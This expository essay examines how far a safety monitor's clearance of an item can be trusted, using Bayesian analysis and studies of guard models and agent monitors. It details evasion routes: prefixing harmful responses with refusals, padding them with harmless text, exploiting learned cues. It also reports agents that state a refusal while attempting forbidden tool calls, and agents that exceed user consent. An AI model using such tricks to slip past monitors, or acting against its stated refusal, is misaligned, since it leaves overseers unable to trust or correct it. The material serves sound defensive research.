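# What Grounds a Safety Monitor's Verdict That Nothing Is Wrong

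## What a benign verdict says and how much it is worth

A safety monitor is a system that judges whether a text or an action is harmful or forbidden. Companies that offer large language models run monitors alongside them because some users try to extract dangerous material and because the models sometimes do things nobody asked for. The second problem has grown as models have become agents, which run commands, edit files and send data on a user's behalf. If the monitor flags an item, the system blocks it or passes it to a person. Otherwise, the monitor issues a clearance (a benign verdict), and the item goes through.

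Safety monitors clear far more runs than they flag, so anyone who relies on one is nearly always relying on its verdict that nothing is wrong. OpenAI ran a monitor over its own coding agents for five months and tens of millions of recorded runs. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, about 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staff who were attacking the system to test it, and none reached the highest level.

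Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of work files. The agent sorts the documents, removes some duplicates and then issues a command that deletes a subfolder named "old". A monitor examines the command and clears it. The subfolder may have held outdated drafts or the only copy of last year's accounts. How much the clearance should reassure the user depends on what information the monitor had, how it reached its verdict, and how often it clears commands that do damage.

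### What monitors read

In *SoK*, a survey of defenses against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) sort monitors by whether they act before the model receives the prompt, while it computes, or after it has answered. They also sort them by technique, into fixed rules (such as keyword lists), trained classifiers, and language models that make a judgment. A language model trained or prompted for this job is called a guard model. A typical example is Llama Guard 4, which Meta documents in *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. It judges either the user's prompt or the model's response, and when it judges a response, it also receives the prompt for context.

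Agents need monitors that judge actions. Claude Code, a coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a language model approves or blocks commands in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains that this monitor receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own remarks so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to approve a command, and removes the results of earlier commands because they may contain planted instructions. In the folder case, the monitor would therefore have the request to tidy up and the delete command, but not the file listing that the agent consulted in between. Anthropic acknowledges that if the user never named the job an agent wants to cancel, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. A more recent version fills one such gap by giving the monitor a summary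 of unsaved programming work before a command that could discard it.

Some monitors also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer or action. Others are probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations instead of text. Activations are the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes a text. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes to detect statements that the model itself takes to be false, and compared these probes with monitors that read only an agent's actions. Developers combine the types of monitor, mainly to save money. The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses a cheap probe as its first stage and a more expensive combination of a probe and a separate classifier as its second.

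### From a score to a verdict

Most monitors compute a score before giving a verdict. Llama Guard 3 generates the word "safe" or "unsafe", and Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* explains how to get a score by treating the probability of the first output token as the probability of "unsafe", which is then compared with a threshold. The text-reading monitors that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested give each step of an agent's work a suspicion score from 0 to 100. A few monitors don't produce a score. *WildGuard*, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives yes-or-no answers on whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal.

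Where there is a score *s* and a threshold *τ*, the monitor flags an item if *s* ≥ *τ* and clears it otherwise. Two kinds of error follow, and *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, defines them in the usual way:

$$
m = \frac{\text{harmful items that the monitor clears}}{\text{all harmful items}}, \qquad
f = \frac{\text{harmless items that the monitor flags}}{\text{all harmless items}}
$$

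The miss rate *m* is the fraction of dangerous cases the monitor lets through, and the false-alarm rate *f* is the fraction of benign cases it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging reduces *m* but raises *f*.

Auto mode shows the trade-off between false alarms and misses. Its monitor starts with a fast filter that gives only a yes or no and is instructed to lean toward blocking. Only the commands it flags go on to a slower second stage, which reasons before it decides. Anthropic measured the false-alarm rate on 10,000 real commands from its employees' sessions and the miss rate on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The fast filter alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. It could hardly have reduced misses, because it doesn't review commands that the filter cleared.

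Other monitors miss far more. *StepSafe* (2026), a study of how early monitors catch an agent's mistakes, found that the guard model Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B flagged 43.7% of unsafe runs but only 24.4% before the harm was done. Its miss rate is therefore 56%, or 76% if late flags count as misses, as they should for a user whose accounts are already gone.

### The two verdicts are not mirror images

A flag usually comes with something to check. When Llama Guard 4 flags a text, it must output "unsafe" followed by a list of the categories that the text violates, such as violent crime or privacy. When it clears a text, it outputs only "safe". The monitor in *PGuard* (2026) scores a response as the model writes it, and a flag identifies the word at which the probability of a particular category of harm reached its threshold. Clearing the response means that no category reached its threshold at any word,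 which nobody can check by looking at one place in the response.

Definitions of harmlessness often have the same negative form. Under the labeling instructions in *AgentDoG* (2026), which describes a guard model for agents, a run is safe if the agent executes no unsafe action. The definition is sensible, but it specifies no feature for a monitor to find in a safe run.

In Wang and colleagues' formal definition, a monitor returns "allow" if it deems the content permissible and "block" otherwise, so the default is to block. A threshold on a harm score reverses the default, because the monitor blocks only what reaches the threshold. The allowed items can then include not only those it examined well and found harmless, but also items in a language it handles badly and items whose harm lies in a file it never received. Software around the monitor can correct for the crudest failures. One published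 wrapper for *WildGuard* treats a request as failed if it cannot parse the guard model's verdict, so garbled output never counts as clearance. But this rule can't catch a well-formed verdict that misclassifies a harmful item as harmless.

Systems with several stages widen the gap because they concentrate computation on suspicious items. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a probe with two thresholds. Uncertain cases that score between them go to a language model that uses more compute, while everything below the lower threshold passes on the probe's score alone. In the auto mode figures, 91.5% of harmless commands clear the fast filter, each on a single yes-or-no output produced without reasoning. This is reasonable engineering, but it means that the typical clearance gets the least computation of any verdict.

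### Three grounds for a clearance

In the example of the deleted subfolder, the monitor could have cleared the command for at least three quite different reasons, and its output would have been the same each time.

The monitor could have searched for harm and found none. In this case, it lists the subfolder's contents, looks for recent files and files without a copy elsewhere, and finds neither. This is a good ground for the verdict because the search would probably have found the only copy of the accounts if it had been there.

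The monitor could have relied on features that usually accompany harmless commands. The subfolder is named "old", the request was about tidying, and the command resembles thousands of housekeeping commands that did no damage. These features are some evidence of safety, since most folders named "old" are dispensable, but the folder would have had the same name if the accounts had been inside. A learned rule that clears an item because of such a feature is a benign shortcut, and the feature that triggers it is its cue. Training can instill these rules unintentionally. For example, *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) placed retrieved documents next to the query that a guard model had to judge, and found that harmless Wikipedia text pushed verdicts toward "safe". This reduced false alarms on harmless queries but also made the model more likely to miss harmful ones.

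Finally, the monitor could have had positive evidence that the conditions for acceptable behavior hold. For example, the user might have written, "Delete the folder called old, I have a backup." The monitor can then clear the deletion because the user permitted it, without assessing whether the files matter.

These grounds are not cleanly separated. Anthropic looked at the dangerous commands that its monitor had let through and found that in most of them the monitor had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a batch of proposed code changes), and the monitor treated this as approval for a forced overwrite of the project's history, which the user had never mentioned. Anthropic calls what the monitor found "approval-shaped evidence". An approval that does not cover the action in question is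 only a feature that tends to accompany acceptable actions, so a monitor that accepts it is relying on a cue rather than positive evidence. On paper, auto mode's rules are strict on this point. In one case that Anthropic lists for blocking, which is close to the folder example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent started deleting branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

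### When silence is evidence

Philosophers have debated a general version of this problem under the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that the slogan is false, using the example of a cabin in the snow. If a bear's visit makes tracks more likely, then finding no tracks is evidence that no bear came. This holds only if the person has looked, because someone who stays indoors will see no tracks whether or not a bear came. It also requires that nothing else the person knows breaks the link between bears and tracks. If a friend at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, for example, clean snow is as likely after a visit as without one, so it is not evidence either way.

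Both conditions also apply to monitors. If a monitor clears the folder without having received its contents, its verdict is like the report of someone who stayed indoors. An attacker who knows which cues a monitor responds to, and adds them to harmful items, plays the same role as the friend.

The philosopher Elliott Sober uses the law of likelihood to analyze cases where a search finds nothing. Under this law, an observation favors one hypothesis over another exactly when it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Strevens (2008) infers in *Objective Evidence and Absence* that if finding something would have supported a hypothesis, failing to find it must count against the hypothesis to some degree. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" therefore cannot be literally true, and Sober reads it charitably as a warning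 that absence is often very weak evidence.

For a monitor the ratio is easy to write down. Let *H* mean that an item is harmful and *C* that the monitor clears it. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives in terms of odds:

$$
\frac{P(H\mid C)}{P(\neg H\mid C)} \;=\; \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(C\mid H)}{P(C\mid \neg H)} \;=\; \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{m}{1-f}
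$$

The odds that a cleared item is harmful equal the odds before the check multiplied by a ratio, the miss rate divided by one minus the false-alarm rate. If the ratio is close to 0, the clearance is strong reassurance. If it is 1, the clearance is worthless. If it is above 1, a cleared item is more likely to be harmful than an unchecked one.

In a hypothetical example, 1% of the items a monitor checks are harmful. The monitor misses 20% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless items. The prior odds of harm are 1 to 99, and a clearance multiplies those odds by 0.20/0.99, the miss rate divided by the fraction of harmless items cleared. About 0.2% of cleared items are therefore harmful, a fifth of the original risk. If evaders learn to disguise harmful items and the miss rate rises to 80%, the multiplier becomes 0.80/0.99 and about 0.8% of cleared items are harmful, compared with 1% of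 all items if there were no monitor.

| Of 10,000 items, 100 of them harmful | Miss rate 20% | Miss rate 80% | A monitor that clears everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items cleared | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Harmless items cleared | 9,801 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Harmful share of cleared items | 0.20% | 0.81% | 1.00% |
| Share of all verdicts that are correct | 98.8% | 98.2% | 99.0% |

The last row can mislead, because overall accuracy barely changes when the monitor loses most of its ability to detect harm, and a monitor that clears everything scores highest of the three. The number of flags does fall, from 179 to 119, but an operator would also expect fewer flags if users had started behaving better.

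In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of which stem from break-ins. His main result was that most alarms will be false unless false alarms are extremely rare. He also calculated the chance that a record is benign when it raises no alarm, and found it close to 1 for any realistic false-alarm rate, whatever share of intrusions the detector catches. He called this "the base-rate fallacy in reverse". Because break-ins are so rare, even a detector that caught none of them would be right about 99.998% of the records it passed.

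### What the fraction looks like in practice

Auto mode's full two-stage monitor clears 17% of harmful commands and 99.6% of harmless ones, so a clearance cuts the odds of harm to about a sixth. That figure is an average over two routes to a clearance. The fast filter passes 6.6% of the harmful commands and 91.5% of the harmless ones, a ratio of about 0.07. The second stage releases a further 10.4% of the harmful commands and 8.1% of the harmless ones after the filter flags them, a ratio of about 1.3. On these numbers, a command cleared after the second stage's careful reasoning is slightly more likely to be harmful than one picked at random before any monitoring. The 1.3 is rough because it is based on only 52 harmful cases, and the true value could well be below 1. Still, a clearance from the fast filter is much stronger evidence that a command is harmless, and the user can't tell which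 route a clearance took because the outcome looks the same.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session where one permission request had been swapped for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught the command 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Real users turn down about 3% of permission requests. If the testers refused harmless requests at that rate, they were roughly 0.89 times as likely to approve a dangerous command as a harmless one (0.86/0.97), so their approval was almost no evidence of safety. The same ratio for the monitor was near 0.11, assuming that it still raised few false alarms. The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, blocking about 17% early in the session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

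A monitor's miss rate depends on the collection of harmful items used to measure it. Versions of this monitor have missed 17% of real overreaching actions, 5.7% of synthetic attempts to leak data, 11% of the commands in the experiment with testers, and 7% of the attacks that the firm Apollo Research built to defeat it. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic. The miss rate can also vary within a collection. If the average is 20%, the monitor could be missing a fifth of the harmful items more or less at random, or it could be missing 80% of the quarter that carry some cue and catching all the others. In the second case, a clearance is excellent evidence that an item without the cue is harmless but almost no evidence that an item with it is, and an evader only needs to add the cue to harmful items.

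In a reply to Sober, Strevens gives the example of an expedition that looks for the fossil of an intermediate species and finds none. Everyone can agree that the expedition would find nothing if the species never existed. The chance of finding nothing if the species did exist depends on where the animals lived, how they died and whether the ground preserved them, and experts can reasonably differ on all of it. So the failed search counts against the species having existed, but nobody can say by how much, and Strevens concludes that absence of this kind is not objective evidence. Monitors are in much the same position. Harmless items are plentiful, so a developer can measure the false-alarm rate well; auto mode's rests on 10,000 commands. The miss rate, which is the numerator of the formula, is harder to estimate because it requires harmful items of the kind that will actually turn up, including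 disguised ones, and for real overreach there were 52.

There are four competing views about what should fill that gap. The first is that a low miss rate on realistic harmful items is enough, whichever features the monitor used. The second is that the training data is at fault and should include near-miss examples, meaning harmless items that resemble harmful ones and harmful items that look innocent, so that the monitor can no longer succeed by relying on cues. The third is to build a monotone detector, whose harm score can never fall when someone adds content, so that harmless material cannot offset harmful material. The fourth and strictest is default deny, under which the monitor clears an action only on positive evidence that it is permitted and refuses everything else.

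## How training teaches monitors to recognize harmlessness by its usual signs

Some of the clearest early measurements of a benign shortcut come from medicine. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, studied a classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into malignant and benign. Their images came from a public archive of 19,298 benign lesions and 2,506 malignant ones. About 46% of the benign photographs showed a colored patch used for calibrating colors, while none of the malignant ones did. The patch has nothing to do with cancer, but every lesion photographed with one in this archive was benign.

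The researchers trained a standard image network on the archive and then pasted patches into test photographs of malignant lesions. The network now classified most of the cancers as benign, and the share it detected fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. The researchers had removed photographs in which the patch covered part of the lesion, and filling the same area with artificial skin had little effect, so the patch itself was responsible.

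They ran the reverse test with inpainting, which fills a region of an image with plausible pixels. When they painted skin over the patches in benign photographs, only 21.1% of the verdicts changed to malignant. The network could therefore reach most of its correct benign verdicts without the patch, even though a patch was usually enough to outweigh visible signs of cancer.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem, because the test images came from the same archive and the patches helped there too. The false-alarm rate was 25% on the whole test set and 46% on the images without patches. Reliance on the patches may not explain all of that gap, since Nauta and colleagues suspect that patches tend to appear beside lesions that are easier to classify.

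To correct this, Nauta and colleagues painted over every patch in the training images and retrained the network. Its overall accuracy hardly changed, and removing patches from benign test images now made almost no difference. But pasting patches into malignant images still cut detection from 83.9% to 51.2%, probably, they say, because the retrained network had never encountered a patch and reacted to it unpredictably. To learn to ignore patches, the network would presumably have needed to see them next to malignant lesions as well, which is the idea behind near-miss examples.

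### How an easy feature crowds out the others

A classifier learns from labeled examples. For each one, it computes a probability *p* for the correct label, and training adjusts its weights to raise *p*. The usual measure of error, cross-entropy, is −log *p*, so it depends only on the probability and not on the features that produced it. When a classifier is trained on images of skin lesions, relying on a calibration patch in the image therefore reduces the error just as well as relying on the lesion's border.

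The simplest kind of classifier adds up weighted features to get a harm score. One training example changes the weight of feature *j* by

$$
\Delta w_j = \eta\,(1-p)\,y\,x_j
$$

where *η* is the step size, *y* is +1 for a harmful example and −1 for a harmless one, and *x<sub>j</sub>* is the strength of the feature in that example. Suppose a feature appears often, always in the same form and only in harmless examples. Every occurrence pushes its weight the same way, and the weight quickly becomes strongly negative. A feature that is rarer, or that takes a thousand different forms, gets weaker pushes.

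The factor (1 − *p*) explains why learning then slows down. Both *p* and the factor start at about 0.5. Once the easy feature has brought *p* to 0.99, the factor is 0.01, and the same example changes every weight at a fiftieth of the original rate. The harder features lose most of their training signal before the classifier has learned them. Deep networks build their own features rather than receiving a fixed list, but with this measure of error the same factor scales every adjustment to their weights.

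*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect (the gradient determines how training adjusts the weights). The paper analyzes a class in which every example has one feature and only some examples have another. The network never becomes confident about an example that has only the rarer feature, even though that feature also identifies the class perfectly. The researchers also trained a network on brightened photographs of dogs and darkened photographs of cats. It then sorted ordinary photographs by brightness alone.

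*Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows that a slight change in the data can trigger the effect. The researchers trained a small network on points in a plane that belonged to two classes. In one arrangement, the network had to use both coordinates to separate the classes. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, the horizontal coordinate was almost enough on its own, and the network did not use the vertical one. Longer training, a different optimizer or architecture, and the standard techniques against overfitting did not change this.

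Starvation is only partial when the cue is missing from many examples. More than half of the benign skin photographs had no patch, so *p* stayed low for them and the network had to learn something about lesions. The resulting classifier judges most items reasonably well but clears nearly anything that carries the cue.

### Why the harmless class is vulnerable

A text is usually harmful because of something it contains, such as working instructions for a weapon, and it is harmless if it contains nothing of that kind. So if a classifier learns a positive sign of harmlessness, that sign nearly always accompanies harmless examples without making them harmless. The main exception is evidence of permission, which text classifiers rarely receive.

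Language models' responses contain many such signs. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), a study of language models that act as safety judges, lists several. Models usually apologize when they refuse an unsafe request, so apologies are associated with safe responses. Safe responses about contested facts often cite sources, and refusals often end with an offer to help with something else. The researchers added such features to responses and concluded that the judges are not robust to them.

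The way developers collect examples adds to the problem. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers often take the harmless responses in a guard model's training set from models with safety training, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and the harmful responses from models without it. Any stylistic habit that distinguishes the two groups of models then also distinguishes the responses labeled harmless from those labeled harmful.

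Models can evidently pick up such traces of origin. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, built a benchmark for monitors, using an uncensored model from the company Mistral to write its synthetic harmful requests. In the first run, a small Mistral model won by a wide margin, with a detection rate of about 97%. When the researchers had a different model paraphrase those 380 requests, the small model's detection rate fell to 94%, while no other monitor's score changed materially. They attribute the drop to a "fingerprint" that the related model could recognize. This is a single case with a three-point difference, and the trace helped a monitor to flag items rather than to clear them. But training a guard model on harmless examples from one source and harmful ones from another rewards it for using the same kind of information.

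### Refusals as a cue

Feng and colleagues tested one cue in detail, a sentence in which the model declines the user's request. They began with WildGuardMix, the training set of *WildGuard*, and GR-Train, the training set of GuardReasoner, a family of guard models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The responses to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix include 10,651 refusals, all labeled harmless. GR-Train has 19,750 refusals, 114 of them labeled harmful.

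A guard could clear every refusal and flag every other response without understanding the content. This rule would correctly classify about 89% of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix and about 93% of the 43,074 in GR-Train. In WildGuardMix, the guard would never be penalized for clearing a refusal of a harmful prompt. The rule is sensible because most refusals are harmless, but it would wrongly clear a response that contains both a refusal and the harmful material.

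To test whether guards had learned the rule, the researchers inserted a short refusal at the start of each of the 282 harmful responses in WildGuard's test set. They tried three refusals based on common expressions in WildGuardMix. As controls, they inserted three sentences that were not refusals, such as an irrelevant statement of fact. A response counts as flipped if the guard originally flagged it and at least one of the three sentences made the guard clear it. The table gives the results for nine guards, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B), and for a repair that seven of them later received.

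| Guard model | Training data | Flipped by a refusal | Flipped by a neutral sentence | Flipped by a refusal after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% | 8.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | undisclosed | 18.1% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | undisclosed | 6.4% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
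| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | undisclosed | 8.9% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | undisclosed | 6.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% | not attempted |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% | not attempted |

WildGuard flagged 67.4% of the unmodified harmful responses, and adding refusals lowered that by 37.7 percentage points, so its miss rate rose from about 33% to about 70%. Because WildGuard clears nearly all harmless responses, a clearance multiplies the odds of harm by roughly the miss rate. An ordinary clearance therefore cuts those odds to about a third, but if harmful responses routinely came with a refusal, a clearance would cut them only to about 70% of their previous value.

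The two guards trained on Aegis2 data were hardly more sensitive to refusals than to neutral sentences. Aegis2's developers added 5,200 synthetic safe responses that refuse directly, explain a danger, suggest an alternative or steer the conversation elsewhere, so refusal is only one of many ways for a response in that dataset to be harmless. This result fits the theory that the training data creates the shortcut, but the comparison isn't controlled, because the guards also differ in their underlying models and the rest of their data.

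For three of the four guards whose training data is undisclosed, refusals at the start of a response provide only weak evidence. They flipped just two to four percentage points more responses than neutral sentences did, or 6 to 11 of the 282. Effects were stronger on a second test set, taken from Aegis2, where a refusal at the end of the response flipped 23.9% of harmful responses for the larger Llama Guard 3 and 39.1% for the smaller one. However, the controls cover only the start of responses, so some of this effect could come from adding any sentence at the end.

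The refusal's position mattered less than one might expect. On WildGuard's own test set, a refusal at the start of a response flipped 37.7% of its verdicts, compared with about 19% for one in the middle or at the end. On the Aegis2 test set, 55% to 59% flipped regardless of position. These flips are hard to defend as judgments about content, since a refusal in the last line doesn't withdraw instructions that the reader already has.

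Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family. The gap averaged 6 to 7.5 percentage points across both test sets and all three positions in each of the three families that Feng and colleagues could compare. This matters for systems that use a small monitor as their first stage. However, WildGuard did worst despite being among the larger guards.

The guards were responding to the expression of refusal, not only to isolated words. When the researchers cut the refusals into pieces, a bare apology flipped WildGuard's verdict on 7.1% of harmful responses, compared with 37.7% for an apology followed by a full refusal. A fragment that didn't decline anything flipped none. This differs from the keyword bias that other researchers have found in guard models.

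The guards sometimes misclassified the whole response as a refusal, which explains some of the inserted sentences' effect but leaves much of it unexplained. Five of the guards give a separate verdict on whether the response refuses. Among the cases where an inserted sentence flipped the harm verdict, the refusal verdict also changed from "complied" to "refused" in 19% to 66%, depending on the guard.

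### Removing the shortcut from a trained guard

Feng and colleagues then repaired seven of the guards without changing their weights. A guard model contains attention heads, which carry information between words, and neurons, which process it. The method learns an on-off switch for each head and neuron, dividing them into a group to keep and a group to remove. It trains the switches so that the first group reproduces the guard's correct verdicts and the second reproduces the wrong verdicts that refusals had caused, with a penalty to keep the second group small. The researchers used up to 300 examples in which a refusal had flipped the verdict, plus 150 ordinary responses, and then permanently disabled the components in the second group.

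The repair cut the average share of harmful responses that a refusal could flip from 16.4% to 3.4%. The researchers had optimized the switches only on refusals at the start of a response, but the share also fell from 7.7% to 2.3% for refusals in the middle and from 12.2% to 2.8% for those at the end. On BeaverTails, a dataset not used in the repair, the average for refusals at the start fell from 17% to 4%. These results suggest that the same components produce much of the effect in all these settings. The guards still detected 96.9% of real refusals, compared with 98.9% before the repair.

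Some of the improvement may come from guards flagging more of everything. The smaller Llama Guard 3 went from detecting 64% of unmodified harmful responses to 77%, but its published scores imply that its false-alarm rate on WildGuard's test set roughly doubled, from about 6% to 12%. WildGuard's own false-alarm rate rose less, from about 2% to 3%. Both GuardReasoner models kept a substantial part of the shortcut. The shortcut can also be closely tied to useful abilities. A variant of the repair that disabled only neurons in WildGuard eliminated the flips at the start of responses, but the guard then detected just 30% of ordinary harmful responses.

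The repair also requires someone to know the cue in advance. Feng and colleagues could build their examples because they already suspected that refusals were the cue, and the method offers no obvious way to find a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

### Harmless surroundings and length

A cue can also lie outside the text the monitor is supposed to judge. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, placing harmless Wikipedia passages next to a harmful query changed the verdicts of five guards in 10.9% of cases on average. Of those changes, 72% turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. The rate of change ranged from 3% to 24% across the guards and was highest for Llama Guard 4. Telling the guards to ignore the documents reduced the number of changes but increased the share that turned correct verdicts into wrong ones for four of the five guards. More reasoning helped only slightly in the one model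 tested.

The researchers offer two explanations. Guards may have learned to associate informational text with safe content, which would be a benign shortcut like the refusal cue. Alternatively, the extra material may make the case harder to judge, and a guard that is uncertain may default to "safe". In that case, the added text would only need to be complicated, even if it didn't look innocent. A single document caused most of the effect, and randomly chosen articles also changed many verdicts. Neither finding settles which explanation is right, although an effect that is nearly complete after one document looks more like a response to a cue than a gradual loss of focus.

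The effect of length alone is better documented. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) embedded short harmful and harmless texts in Wikipedia passages and tested 15 guard configurations at total lengths of about 250 to 32,000 words. Between the shortest and longest versions, detection of harmful texts fell by 50 percentage points on average, while the share of harmless texts that the guards cleared barely changed. Llama Guard 4's detection fell from 55.5% to 7.3%, so its clearance lowered the odds that a text was harmful by roughly half at the shortest length but by only about 6% at the longest. ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, cleared every text of 16,000 words or more. Detection fell for every guard, though one built on an OpenAI reasoning model lost only 15 points.

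To separate length from dilution, Chen and colleagues used copies of the harmful text as filler, keeping the word count the same. Detection fell by 18 points, from 85.4% to 67.5%, compared with 51 points when the filler was harmless. Most of the 51-point drop therefore comes from the harmless material rather than from length. In six of the guards, the share of attention on the harmful passage at the moment of decision shrank by a factor of three to five as the filler grew. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) similarly finds that general language models get worse at picking out harmful sentences as the text gets longer and more mixed.

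Dilution isn't quite a benign shortcut, because the guard misses the evidence of harm rather than treating something else as evidence of safety. The control with repeated text can't distinguish between the two because it removes both the dilution and the encyclopedic style, but the attention measurements favor dilution, at least for long texts. The result is the same for someone relying on the clearance. An attacker can cause it by adding padding, but it can also happen without an attacker because long documents are common in ordinary work.

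### Plainly worded requests

Some detectors catch elaborate attacks but pass simple harmful requests, in effect treating plain wording as a sign of harmlessness. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, gave monitors 330 harmful requests in plain language, 30 in each of eleven categories. LLM Guard, an open-source tool, caught none in nine of the categories and one request in each of the other two. Meta's Prompt Guard caught between 0% and 20%, depending on the category. General language models asked to label the same requests did far better in most categories. Both specialized tools recognized some known jailbreaks, so Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that the tools were reacting to the form of an attack rather than to what the user wanted.

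One reply is that some of these tools were built only to catch jailbreaks. A commenter on the researchers' blog post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, argued that a pure jailbreak detector is a reasonable choice against unsophisticated attackers if the model behind it refuses harmful requests that come without a jailbreak. Ordinary users don't use jailbreaks, so false alarms on harmless jailbreak prompts would matter little.

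The researchers answered that people do write convoluted prompts for innocent reasons, such as fiction, and that a good detector should distinguish a request for a pancake recipe from a request for a bomb inside the same elaborate story. They also noted that Llama Guard 4, which Meta designed to judge content, performed poorly even on plain requests, catching between 43% and 87% of them, depending on the category. As for the model behind the detector, they found that Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the requests that it separately classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half.

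The commenter's defense holds if the operator takes a jailbreak detector's clearance to mean only that the prompt does not resemble a known attack. The clearance misleads anyone who treats it as a finding that the request is harmless. On plain requests, LLM Guard cleared more than 99% of the harmful ones, so its clearance gave almost no information about whether a request was harmful.

Content classifiers have improved since then. In tests that Waibl and colleagues published in 2026, the best specialized guard caught 94.9% of plainly worded harmful requests without a false alarm, about as well as the best general models. Dedicated jailbreak detectors still reacted to the form of a request. On harmless requests in a jailbreak format, the median false-alarm rate was 50.4% for specialized systems and 14.2% for general models. Mistaking plain wording for harmlessness is therefore mainly a result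 of using the wrong type of detector, which operators can now largely avoid.

### Agents that refuse and act anyway

The refusal experiments used sentences that researchers had inserted. Two benchmarks from 2026 show that agents sometimes write a refusal while carrying out the harmful action, so the cue will mislead monitors even without an attacker.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools in settings such as a law firm, a pharmaceutical company and a school, and asked them for data they were not supposed to access. Most scenarios used jailbreak techniques, but two of the seven in each setting were plain requests. The researchers counted the cases in which a model's final message refused the request although the model had already attempted a forbidden tool call. Every model did this at least occasionally, even when its instructions told it to check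 whether an action was authorized, for a total of 219 cases in roughly 4,500 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stood out when its instructions encouraged it to use tools, with 211 of its 266 refusals accompanying an attempted forbidden call.

Some of these refusals may have been sincere. A model could open a file to see what it contains, realize the data is confidential and decline to pass it on. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that they can't always rule this out, and they count the attempt to access the data as the violation. Anyone monitoring only the final message would still not learn that the agent had tried to open the file.

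*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models without jailbreaks. It gave them unethical requests phrased as normal office tasks, such as filtering out female job applicants, in five languages and sometimes with a sentence of social pressure. Of the roughly 16,800 runs in which a model made a substantive tool call, a language model judge classified 8.57% as combining a harmful call with a refusal or an ethical objection. That is about 1,400 of all 194,400 runs. The estimate is rough. One of the researchers labeled a small sample by hand, and only two-thirds of the cases the judge had put in this category belonged there. Other judge models also found such cases, but at different rates.

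Evidence that models refuse in chat but comply once they have tools is separate from the results of both benchmarks. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B refused 75% of harmful requests in chat but, once it had tools, didn't maintain its refusal on 52% of the requests it had refused. Refusals in chat are therefore a poor guide to an agent's behavior. But the refusal and the harmful action occur in different runs, so the refusal isn't a misleading cue for a monitor.

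Feng and colleagues tested written responses rather than agents' tool calls, so it is unknown how often a guard would clear mixed runs, in which the agent refuses in words but takes the action anyway. The risk depends largely on what the monitor receives. A guard that reads only the agent's closing message sees the refusal but not the action. One that reads both has the evidence it needs, but may discount it if it has learned that refusals are harmless. Auto mode's monitor never receives the agent's remarks, so a refusal in them can't influence its verdict.

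## The view that a measured miss rate is enough

Someone could accept all of this and still deny that the basis for a monitor's verdict matters. Every classifier relies on whatever predicts the label in its training data. A person relying on a clearance needs to know how far it lowers the odds of harm, which depends only on the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. On this view, a guard that clears refusals is acceptable if it misses 1% of harmful items, and careful weighing of content doesn't make up for missing 30%.

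The view also has a practical advantage, because a developer can measure the miss rate of any monitor without knowing how it works. By contrast, Feng and colleagues could remove the refusal shortcut only because they already suspected it.

### From a test set to a bound

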